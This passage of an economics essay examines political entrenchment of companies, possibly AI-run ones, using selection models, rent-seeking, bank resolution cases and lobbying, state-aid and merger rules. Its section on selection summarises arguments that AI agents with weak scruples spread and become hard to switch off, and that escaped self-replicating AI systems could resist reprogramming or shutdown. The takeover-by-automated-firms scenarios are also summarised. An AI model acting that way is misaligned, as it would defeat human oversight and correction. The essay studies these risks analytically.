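| Growth of surviving companies | 5% | 1% |
| Exit hazard | 8% | 2% |
| Yearly change in the type's total size | −3% | −1% |

Both types shrink, but the productive type shrinks faster, so the ratio of entrenched to productive rises by about 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years. If entrenched companies start with a tenth of the economy, they have 18 percent after 35 years and 31 percent after 70.

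The 2 percent is the gap in exit hazards minus the gap in growth rates:

yearly change in the ratio = (8% − 2%) − (5% − 1%) = 2%

Entrenchment spreads when it cuts a company's annual risk of exit by more than it cuts the company's growth rate, even if entrenched companies aren't better at anything. If protection cut the risk of exit by only three points, to 5 percent, the ratio would fall by 1 percent a year.

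The table leaves out new companies, which make a large difference. Suppose newcomers exactly replace what the economy loses each year, and a tenth of that new business is entrenched. The entrenched share then levels off at 25 percent. Entrenched business shrinks a third as fast as productive business, so it lasts three times as long, and the ratio of entrenched to productive business ends up three times as high among existing companies as among newcomers. If a quarter of new business were entrenched, the share would level off at half. The mix of newcomers therefore matters as much as which companies survive, which makes the Italian finding about connected newcomers more worrying.

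Copying could help the productive type. If other companies copied its methods fast enough to add 3 percent a year to its size, and nobody could copy political influence, the ratio of the political type's size to the productive type's would fall by 1 percent a year. So AI-run companies might be less prone to entrenchment than human-run ones, as long as efficiency is easier to copy than political influence.

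AI would probably also make companies grow and close faster. If they did so ten times as fast as in the table, the ratio would double in three and a half years. Elections and civil service careers would not speed up to match, so the companies that officials deal with could change before the officials had learned how the old ones worked.

### Putting the Italian figures into the model

The Italian firms that employ local politicians do not face the trade-off in the table, because they close less often and also add jobs faster. If we assume that 8 percent of unconnected firms close each year, the estimates imply a closure rate 0.7 points lower for firms with any local politician and 1.9 points lower for firms with a high-ranking one. Connected firms' employment also grew 3.2 points a year faster. Together, these differences would raise their total employment relative to that of other firms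 by 3.9 to 5.1 percent a year, or 17 to 22 percent over a typical connection of about four years.

The productivity of connected firms grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly. These firms employ about a third of workers, so if the gap lasted, it would lower average productivity growth by nearly 0.3 points a year, or by 0.4 points if their share of employment reached half. Selection by size would then both spread political connections and slow productivity growth.

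This calculation probably overstates the role of survival. The model tracks total size, so its closure rate should be the share of business lost when firms close, which is about 2 percent of employment a year in the United States. Connections would lower that rate by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and nearly all of the advantage would come from faster growth.

The advantage from a political connection lasts only as long as the connection, so it could build up over decades only if firms kept renewing their connections. Most of the evidence is correlational, although results from close elections suggest that having an employee on the winning side does make a firm grow.

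### Influence costs money

A company gains less from political influence if it has to pay a lot for it. Akcigit and colleagues found that Italian firms pay employees who are politicians significantly more than their co-workers, and that the premium rises with the politician's rank.

Competition for the same favor raises the price. The economist Gordon Tullock modeled this in 1980 as a contest in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Suppose a favor is worth *V*, one company spends *x* and its rivals spend *Y* in total. The company's expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. It keeps spending until another dollar brings in only one more dollar of expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² equals 1. If there are *n* equal rivals, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the solution is:

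spending by each company = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

For a favor worth $100 million, the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Average gain per rival, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

When ten equal rivals compete for a political favor, seeking it is hardly worthwhile. Political influence would then do little for the average company's growth or survival, so selection would barely favor companies that seek it, although the economy would still lose whatever they spent on seeking the favor.

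Cheaper lobbying would not change this if every rival had it. If AI agents halved the cost of a well-argued letter for all of them, they would spend the same amount and send twice as many letters. But if only one of two rivals had such agents, it would win two times out of three and keep an average of $44 million, against $11 million for the other. That advantage would end once the other rival had them too.

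Real firms spend far less on lobbying than political favors seem to be worth, perhaps because the cost of starting keeps many from lobbying at all. Established firms may keep more of a favor's value than the table implies.

### Governments fall, and foreign rivals don't depend on them

A company's political allies can also lose power. If a change of government once every ten years closes 22 percent of the model's entrenched companies that year, the average share that close each year rises from 2 to 4 percent, and the ratio of entrenched to productive companies stops rising. Some entrenched firms would switch sides in time, but firms close to Indonesia's Suharto had trouble doing so.

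*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when AI systems would evolve to benefit people. It builds on a model by the economists Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, in which the behavior that spreads is the one with the fastest compound growth in a risky environment. The paper finds that selection can favor a mixture of helpful and self-directed behavior because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either does alone.

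The same reasoning applies to political influence. Suppose companies that rely on efficiency grow 2 percent under any government, while companies that rely on influence grow 30 percent under a friendly one and shrink 20 percent under a hostile one. After one term of each, both groups have grown by about 4 percent. A group that divided its money equally between the two approaches at the start of each term would have grown by 5.6 percent. So the companies that do best may be efficient ones that also keep some political contacts, which roughly describes many large firms now.

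Foreign competition also limits entrenchment. A government can give a company contracts and tax relief, but it can't make customers abroad buy from it. In Japan, zombie firms spread much less in manufacturing than in construction, which faced little foreign competition. An AI-run company that manages supplies for local hospitals would not be exposed to foreign competition, but one that sells software across borders would be, unless its own government kept foreign rivals out of the home market.

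### Baumol and the rules of the game

The model takes the growth and exit rates as given, but laws and customs help set them. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige. They may do this by inventing things or by extracting money from others, depending mostly on which brings greater rewards under the prevailing rules.

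His examples come from history. In ancient Rome, a person of rank could respectably get rich from land, lending or public office, but not from trade or industry, which freed slaves largely ran. Cicero, an honest governor, still made 2.2 million sesterces in two years in one province. The Romans had the water mill but made little use of it. By the early 1300s, when industry paid better, Paris had 68 mills on less than a mile of the Seine.

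Baumol's most useful example for this question is England's Statute of Monopolies, the 1624 law that restricted the Crown's power to grant monopolies. The law may have led rent-seekers to turn to farming and industry, but Baumol points out that the result might have been the same if none of them had changed their behavior and more of them had failed. In the model, raising the exit hazard of entrenched companies from 2 to 5 percent turns their 2 percent yearly gain into a 1 percent loss, although no company behaves differently.

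Baumol relied on historians' work and writes that none of it amounts to a formal test. Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, later compared US states and found support for the theory, with more productive entrepreneurship where institutions were better. However, thriving businesses may also improve institutions. Akcigit and colleagues cite research on the Venetian Republic, where politically connected craft guilds patented less.

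Baumol thought it more practical to change the rules than to change what entrepreneurs want. That may be less true of AI agents, since an owner can instruct them not to seek political favors. But that owner would give up the benefits of those favors, and without a rule that also binds competitors, owners who let their agents seek favors would have the advantage.

### Does selection make AI selfish?

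Hendrycks makes a broader and more pessimistic argument than Baumol. He expects companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI agents because those that don't will fall behind. He argues that the agents that get results will spread, and that weak scruples help them get results. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. He also expects successful agents to become part of power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, making them hard to turn off. That would entrench them even without political connections.

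One of his own examples counts against the idea that such positions last. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a strong advantage by preventing users from removing it and requiring it for certain websites. This gave the browser extra years, but users still moved to better ones, and Microsoft released the last version in 2022. A hospital's only remaining purchasing system might be harder to replace than a browser, though.

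Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people choose which AI systems to use. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years and mostly got docile ones, even though the animals competed fiercely to reproduce. Customers and companies would also prefer obedient AI systems. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), however, Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in software as well as in living things.

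*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current pressures make AI submissive, even sycophantic. It is mainly concerned with chatbots that confirm people's delusions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that people, at least at first, decide which AI systems get computing power and so control which ones multiply, even if the systems design their own successors.

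These are good objections to the claim that AI agents will develop a drive to dominate. They are much weaker against the claim that selection will favor political influence, because the people choosing the agents may want that influence. Owners choose agents that make money, and a tax exemption raises profits. An obedient agent with no ambitions would apply for one if the owner asked, and an agent good at flattery might be particularly effective with officials. Boudry and Friederich discuss nuclear power and aviation, where competition among companies did not simply produce reckless technology, but the safety of those industries also owes a good deal to regulation.

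Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one case, in which AI systems escape human supervision and reproduce on their own. Selection could then, they write, produce systems that resist people who try to reprogram them or switch them off. For AI-run organizations, selection depends on who decides which ones get money and computing power. Owners who expect a return would mostly select for profit, including profit from political influence. Companies that had no human owners and paid for their own copies would be selected only for how well they survived and spread, so Hendrycks's argument would apply to them much more strongly.

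### Power that feeds on itself

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect political influence and growth to reinforce each other. In their account, companies that replace people with AI get richer, use some of the money to shape laws and public opinion in their favor, and get richer still. This resembles Zingales's "Medici vicious circle", but with fewer people involved. Careful owners would not stop it, because companies that kept close human oversight would lose out to faster rivals.

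AI may make political influence more dangerous than it is now. Governments can't ignore their citizens for long, because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Workers receive around 60 percent of US national income. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens and much more reason to protect the companies. Productivity could grow quickly even as those companies became entrenched, so an economist who looked only at output would miss the problem.

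*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a similar scenario, in which a chain of automated companies called the Production Web forms. Software takes over management in one industry after another because companies without it fall behind. The automated companies supply one another with materials, buildings and machines until they no longer need anyone outside the chain. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring an antitrust case based on harm to consumers. In one version, countries that loosen their rules to attract these companies see their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or decline.

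That version challenges the idea that foreign competition limits how much governments protect companies. A government that props up a wasteful company puts its country at a disadvantage, but one that exempts a productive company from rules on pollution, safety or oversight can give its country an advantage. The company's influence would then come from its ability to leave the country.

A common objection to the worry that competition would push AI-run companies to neglect people is that the companies would still belong to somebody. If AI managers faithfully serve the shareholders, the profits go to people, who can spend them on food, clean water or anything else they want. Looking after people would also take only a small share of a rich automated economy's resources, so companies that did so would not fall far behind. The usual reply is that each board would give up a little oversight at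 a time to keep pace with its rivals, though all of them would prefer to slow down together. This is plausible, since companies do cut corners under pressure, but it would happen only if every board kept making the same concession for years while the consequences became easier to see.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks that stories of gradual decline describe how each harm makes the next one worse but leave out how people push back. He expects movements, countermovements and open conflict before any such decline is complete. He borrows an image from Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

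His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organize, and answer that the companies' influence over politics and culture would make this difficult. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, so his argument widens the range of possible outcomes without showing which is likely. But there is already some resistance, since data centers became a liability for politicians in the 2026 midterms. Public anger is a more direct threat to companies that depend on officials than to those that depend on customers. If voters stay hostile to AI, a close relationship with the government could raise an AI-run company's risk of exit instead of lowering it.

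## Which rules have weakened this protection, and would they bind AI-run organizations?

Governments have tried to limit this protection by writing rules that let a large firm fail without a panic, attaching conditions to public aid, restricting political influence, and using competition law to keep markets open. Lawmakers wrote these rules for companies run by people. Some of the rules depend on what a firm's employees do, so they would have little effect on a firm with hardly any employees.

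### Letting a large bank fail

Ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for a bank, because depositors won't wait months for a court to decide who gets what. Since 2008 many countries have given regulators a faster procedure called *resolution*. The regulator takes control of the failing bank, keeps its essential services open and makes its owners and lenders bear the losses. The main tool is *bail-in*, in which the regulator cancels the shares and then cuts creditors' claims or turns them into new shares. A hypothetical bank that loses $40 billion shows how it works:

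| | Before the loss | After the loss and the bail-in |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $500 billion | $460 billion |
| Deposits and other protected debts | $430 billion | $430 billion |
| Loss-absorbing bonds | $45 billion | None |
| Shareholders' money | $25 billion | $30 billion, owned by the former bondholders |

The old shareholders lose all $25 billion and the bondholders lose $15 billion. Depositors lose nothing, and the government pays nothing. This works only if the bank owes enough debt of the right kind. A 2015 international standard therefore requires the largest global banks to issue a minimum amount of *loss-absorbing debt*, which investors buy knowing that regulators may convert it. Large banks must also write wind-down plans, often called living wills.

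The procedure has worked at least once on a fairly large bank. In June 2017 European regulators wiped out the shareholders and about €2 billion of junior debt at Spain's Banco Popular, then sold the bank to Santander for one euro. Bond prices also suggest that lenders to the biggest American banks consider a rescue less likely than they did before 2008.

But regulators set their plans aside when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, though the bank had filed a living will only the year before. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) describes how US officials guaranteed even the bank's uninsured deposits and the Federal Reserve offered emergency support to the whole banking sector. The rescue protected the bank's customers but not its shareholders, who got nothing.

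Zhang argues that regulators can't tell during a panic whether one bank's trouble is isolated or the start of a wider crisis, and that they won't try an untested tool when a mistake could destroy millions of jobs. Politically connected investors also called publicly for a rescue, including David Sacks, who later, as the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout of AI companies.

### Why Switzerland did not use its plan

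The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had spent months preparing to resolve Credit Suisse. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the plan was ready on Sunday, March 19. It would have wiped out the shareholders, turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares and replaced the management. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times the ratio it had reported for the end of 2022.

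The authorities preferred a sale to UBS, partly because Credit Suisse's main problem was withdrawals rather than a lack of capital. Four days earlier they had confirmed that it met its capital requirements, but customers kept withdrawing money, and nobody knew whether they would trust a recapitalized Credit Suisse on its own. Officials also feared that heavy losses for bondholders, so soon after the American bank failures, would frighten lenders to other banks. Converting the bonds into shares raised legal problems too, because American investors held many of the bonds and US law treats such a conversion as a sale of securities, which must be registered or exempt.

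The fear of wider damage may have been exaggerated. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large investors, and their prevailing view was that the market had expected a bail-in and saw the bank's troubles as specific to that bank.

It is also uncertain whether Switzerland would have used the plan if the sale had fallen through. FINMA said it would have done so that day. But a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, quoted by the economist Niepelt, found that the authorities were also considering temporary public ownership and a forced merger, and that it remains unclear which option they would have chosen.

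The plan also relied on the central bank to lend up to 100 billion francs with a state guarantee. Niepelt and his co-authors argue that a standing promise of such loans, which the Swiss government has proposed, would subsidize a bank's bonds. They estimate that UBS's too-big-to-fail status saved it at least $2.9 billion in 2022. UBS is now larger, and in September 2025 FINMA (2025) judged that a bail-in of the bank would work but that its separate emergency plan was not yet ready to use.

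Zhang suggests extending the American rules to banks just below the largest, so that regulators can practice when less is at stake. That would probably help, but Silicon Valley Bank was roughly that size, with about $209 billion in assets, and officials were still afraid to let its large depositors take losses.

### Could an AI provider have a wind-down plan?

A bank in resolution mainly needs its customers to leave their money where it is, but an AI provider needs electricity, chips and engineers every day, and may lose money even before it pays interest. Suppose a provider owes $20 billion and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns, before interest. Turning all its debt into shares would end the interest payments but not the monthly loss. If the hospitals and banks that rely on it needed six months to switch to another provider, somebody would have to cover $6 billion in losses.

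In some industries, Britain handles this problem through special administration, in which the person in charge of the insolvent company has to put the public service first. The government funds the process and recovers its money ahead of other creditors. Parry, Vaccari and Chapagain (2026), in *A Critical Review of UK Special Administrations and Their Alternatives*, count 21 such regimes and note that none covers digital infrastructure. They propose replacing these regimes with a single one for any provider whose failure would seriously threaten public welfare, and such a provider could be an AI company.

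New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, an American advocacy proposal, goes further by having a federal receiver take over failed technology companies that customers can't quickly replace. The receiver would keep them running and freeze their code and models so that nobody could delete or export them. Shareholders would lose everything, and the company would become a public research utility. A levy on the industry would pay for all this, including the $6 billion, though the fund might run out if several companies failed together. The group warns that a liquidation would cut customers off abruptly. A company can keep trading in bankruptcy while it reorganizes, as General Motors did, but only if someone lends it the money.

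Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, suggests saving a failed company's equipment but not the company. Governments would buy data centers from bankrupt owners at low prices and turn them into a public cloud, possibly starting with an existing program for researchers. He also proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking, to split the companies that make models from those that own data centers. A developer's failure would then be less likely to shut down the data centers it uses, although they would still lose a customer.

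Customers can't count on bankruptcy law to protect them. Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) says American bankruptcy law has not fully adapted to AI. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a customer with a license to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can probably keep using them if the vendor goes bankrupt, but a customer who only buys access may lose it. Most users of the best models only buy access. Even if they had the weights, they would usually need a data center to run them, according to Bristows, another law firm.

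Users can also lose access to a model while its provider is solvent. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 model worldwide, because the company couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Lumenova AI (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the British government then ordered an urgent review of what losing such models would cost.

Some proposals therefore put duties on customers. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service when their AI stops working, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water flowing. It finds that no current law requires this. Financial regulators have gone furthest. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes British and EU rules that extend supervision to the technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. A country would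 have much less reason to rescue an AI supplier if its hospitals could manage without that supplier for a few weeks.

If AI agents ran the failing company, a receiver's job would be easier in some ways. The Financial Stability Board says that a shortage of ready information and weak plans for keeping key staff can slow the sale of a failed bank. Agents don't resign, and they could produce accounts in hours. But the receiver would rely on the failed company's own agents to describe its condition, and replacing the management would mean replacing software that customers were using.

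The threat of losses would also work differently in a firm run by AI agents. Bail-in is supposed to make a firm careful because its owners and lenders could lose money and its managers could lose their jobs. Agents have no money or career to lose, so the pressure would have to come from the owners and lenders, or from the lenders alone if the company had no human owners.

### Conditions on public aid

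European Union law generally forbids state aid that distorts competition unless the European Commission approves it. Under the Commission's 2014 guidelines, a government can lend to a failing firm for up to six months while the firm works out a plan. Longer-term aid comes with conditions:

- The firm must have a realistic plan to become viable without further help.
- A large firm normally has to cover at least half the cost of restructuring from its own resources or private investors.
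- Shareholders have to absorb losses before the state does.
- The firm may have to sell parts of its business, to limit the harm to competitors.
- With narrow exceptions, it can't get such aid again for ten years, a rule known as "one time, last time".

The last condition partly solves the commitment problem, because officials in Brussels, who don't face voters in the firm's home country, make the refusal. At least one firm has closed because of it. In January 2015 the Commission ordered Cyprus Airways to repay more than €65 million, in part because the airline had already received rescue aid in 2007, and the airline stopped flying at once.

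The rules are weaker in a general crisis. The Commission relaxed them in 2008 and again in 2020, when it approved a €6 billion German rescue of Lufthansa. An EU court later struck down that approval. A new company can also take over part of a firm's business without having to repay the firm's illegal aid. In 2021 the Commission ruled that a €900 million loan to the Italian airline Alitalia was illegal. But it did not make ITA, the new state-owned airline that took over part of the business, repay the money, because it judged ITA to be a different enterprise.

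An AI-run company could exploit that distinction more easily, because its owner could copy its software into a new company within a day. To decide whether a new company is really the old one, the Commission looks at the assets and staff transferred, the price, the owners and the timing. Staff transfers would be of little use as a test for an AI-run company. It would help that a newly created firm can't receive rescue aid in its first three years. Governments also have to show that the aid prevents either serious hardship, such as heavy unemployment, or the loss of a service that is hard to replace. For an AI-run company, they would usually have to rely on the second ground.

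The United States has no equivalent system. Ramzanali proposes that Congress stop states and cities from subsidizing data centers, because they bid against one another.

### Lobbying rules written for people

Rules on lobbying and donations make it harder for firms to win special treatment or weaken the other rules. *Easing Capital, Reviving Risk*, a commentary from the economics institute INET, argues that bank lobbying has steadily weakened the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. The Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024) criticizes FINMA, the country's financial regulator, for relaxing the bank's capital requirements.

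The best evidence for limits on donations comes from Lithuania, which banned corporate donations to political parties. In a 2020 study, Audinga Baltrunaite found that after the ban, the chance of winning a public contract fell by about five percentage points for firms that had donated, relative to firms that hadn't. Such a ban would bind an AI-run company as much as any other. A cap on each company's donations might not, because AI agents could set up many companies cheaply. Under a $5,000 cap, an owner of 100 companies could give $500,000, unless the law counted companies with the same owner as one donor.

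Cooling-off periods temporarily bar former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Such connections are valuable to lobbyists. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when the senator left office. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, but they may advise clients in private meanwhile. A former senator could therefore tell a company's AI agents whom to write to and what to say, while the agents made every contact.

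Disclosure rules have a bigger gap. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for a client or employer on lobbying. An employee who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week lobbying counts as a lobbyist, and her company may have to register. If AI agents take over the drafting and her lobbying time falls to four hours, she no longer counts. An agent that writes to officials by itself isn't an individual, so on a plain reading a company whose agents did all its lobbying might not have to register. The EU's register is better designed for this because it covers any person or organization that tries to influence policy.

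Lawmakers could also require lobbyists to disclose AI-written messages. Since 2019, California has banned using undisclosed bots to mislead people about a purchase or an election, but its law doesn't cover lobbying. Disclosure would have exposed the 1,000 computer-written comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan, but it will become less useful to officials as human lobbyists use AI for their own drafts. A more useful rule would make organizations report who paid for a campaign and how many messages they sent.

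### Mergers, and the freedom to switch suppliers

Merger control rules require companies to notify the authorities of large deals, which the authorities can then challenge. These rules seem to discourage harmful mergers. Thomas Wollmann found that after the United States raised the minimum deal size for notification in 2001, mergers between competitors became much more common among the newly exempt deals.

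An AI-run company could absorb a rival without buying it, by licensing its software and records. Microsoft did something similar in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it. Regulators would find it harder to detect two rivals that never merge but set similar prices because they run the same model with similar instructions.

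Rules that make switching easier weaken a supplier's power over customers who would find it hard to leave. Before 1993, American businesses that changed telephone companies lost their toll-free numbers. Brian Viard found that after regulators let customers keep them, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included toll-free service relative to contracts that didn't.

The EU's Data Act applies the idea to cloud computing. Since September 2025 customers have been able to leave a provider with no more than two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to help them move. Switching fees end in January 2027. The law probably covers many AI services, but customers can take only their data with them. Instructions written for one model may work badly on another.

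Such rules could also reduce the pressure for a bailout. In the earlier example of hospitals that order supplies through an AI-run company, rescuing the company was worthwhile only if the hospitals would be slow to replace it. An AI-run customer might switch faster than a hospital, since its agents could rewrite its systems. But if those agents ran on the supplier's model, the customer would be relying on that model to judge whether to replace that same model.

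### Do these rules shut out newcomers?

The main objection to regulating large firms is that they can afford to comply and their challengers can't. The commentator Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, thinks AI developers sometimes seek rules to keep rivals out. The EU's 2018 privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that in the week after it took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The drop in suppliers and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of that year.

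Exempting small firms is the usual way to spare them the burden of such rules. Only the largest global banks have to meet the international standard on loss-absorbing debt, and switching rules mostly help newcomers, who have no customers to lose. But some firms stay small to keep their exemptions. French labor law adds duties at 50 employees, and French firms cluster just below that number. A headcount threshold would be nearly useless for AI-run companies, since one with 40 employees could supply every hospital in a country. Revenue would be a better measure, as would the number of customers who couldn't replace the company within a few weeks.
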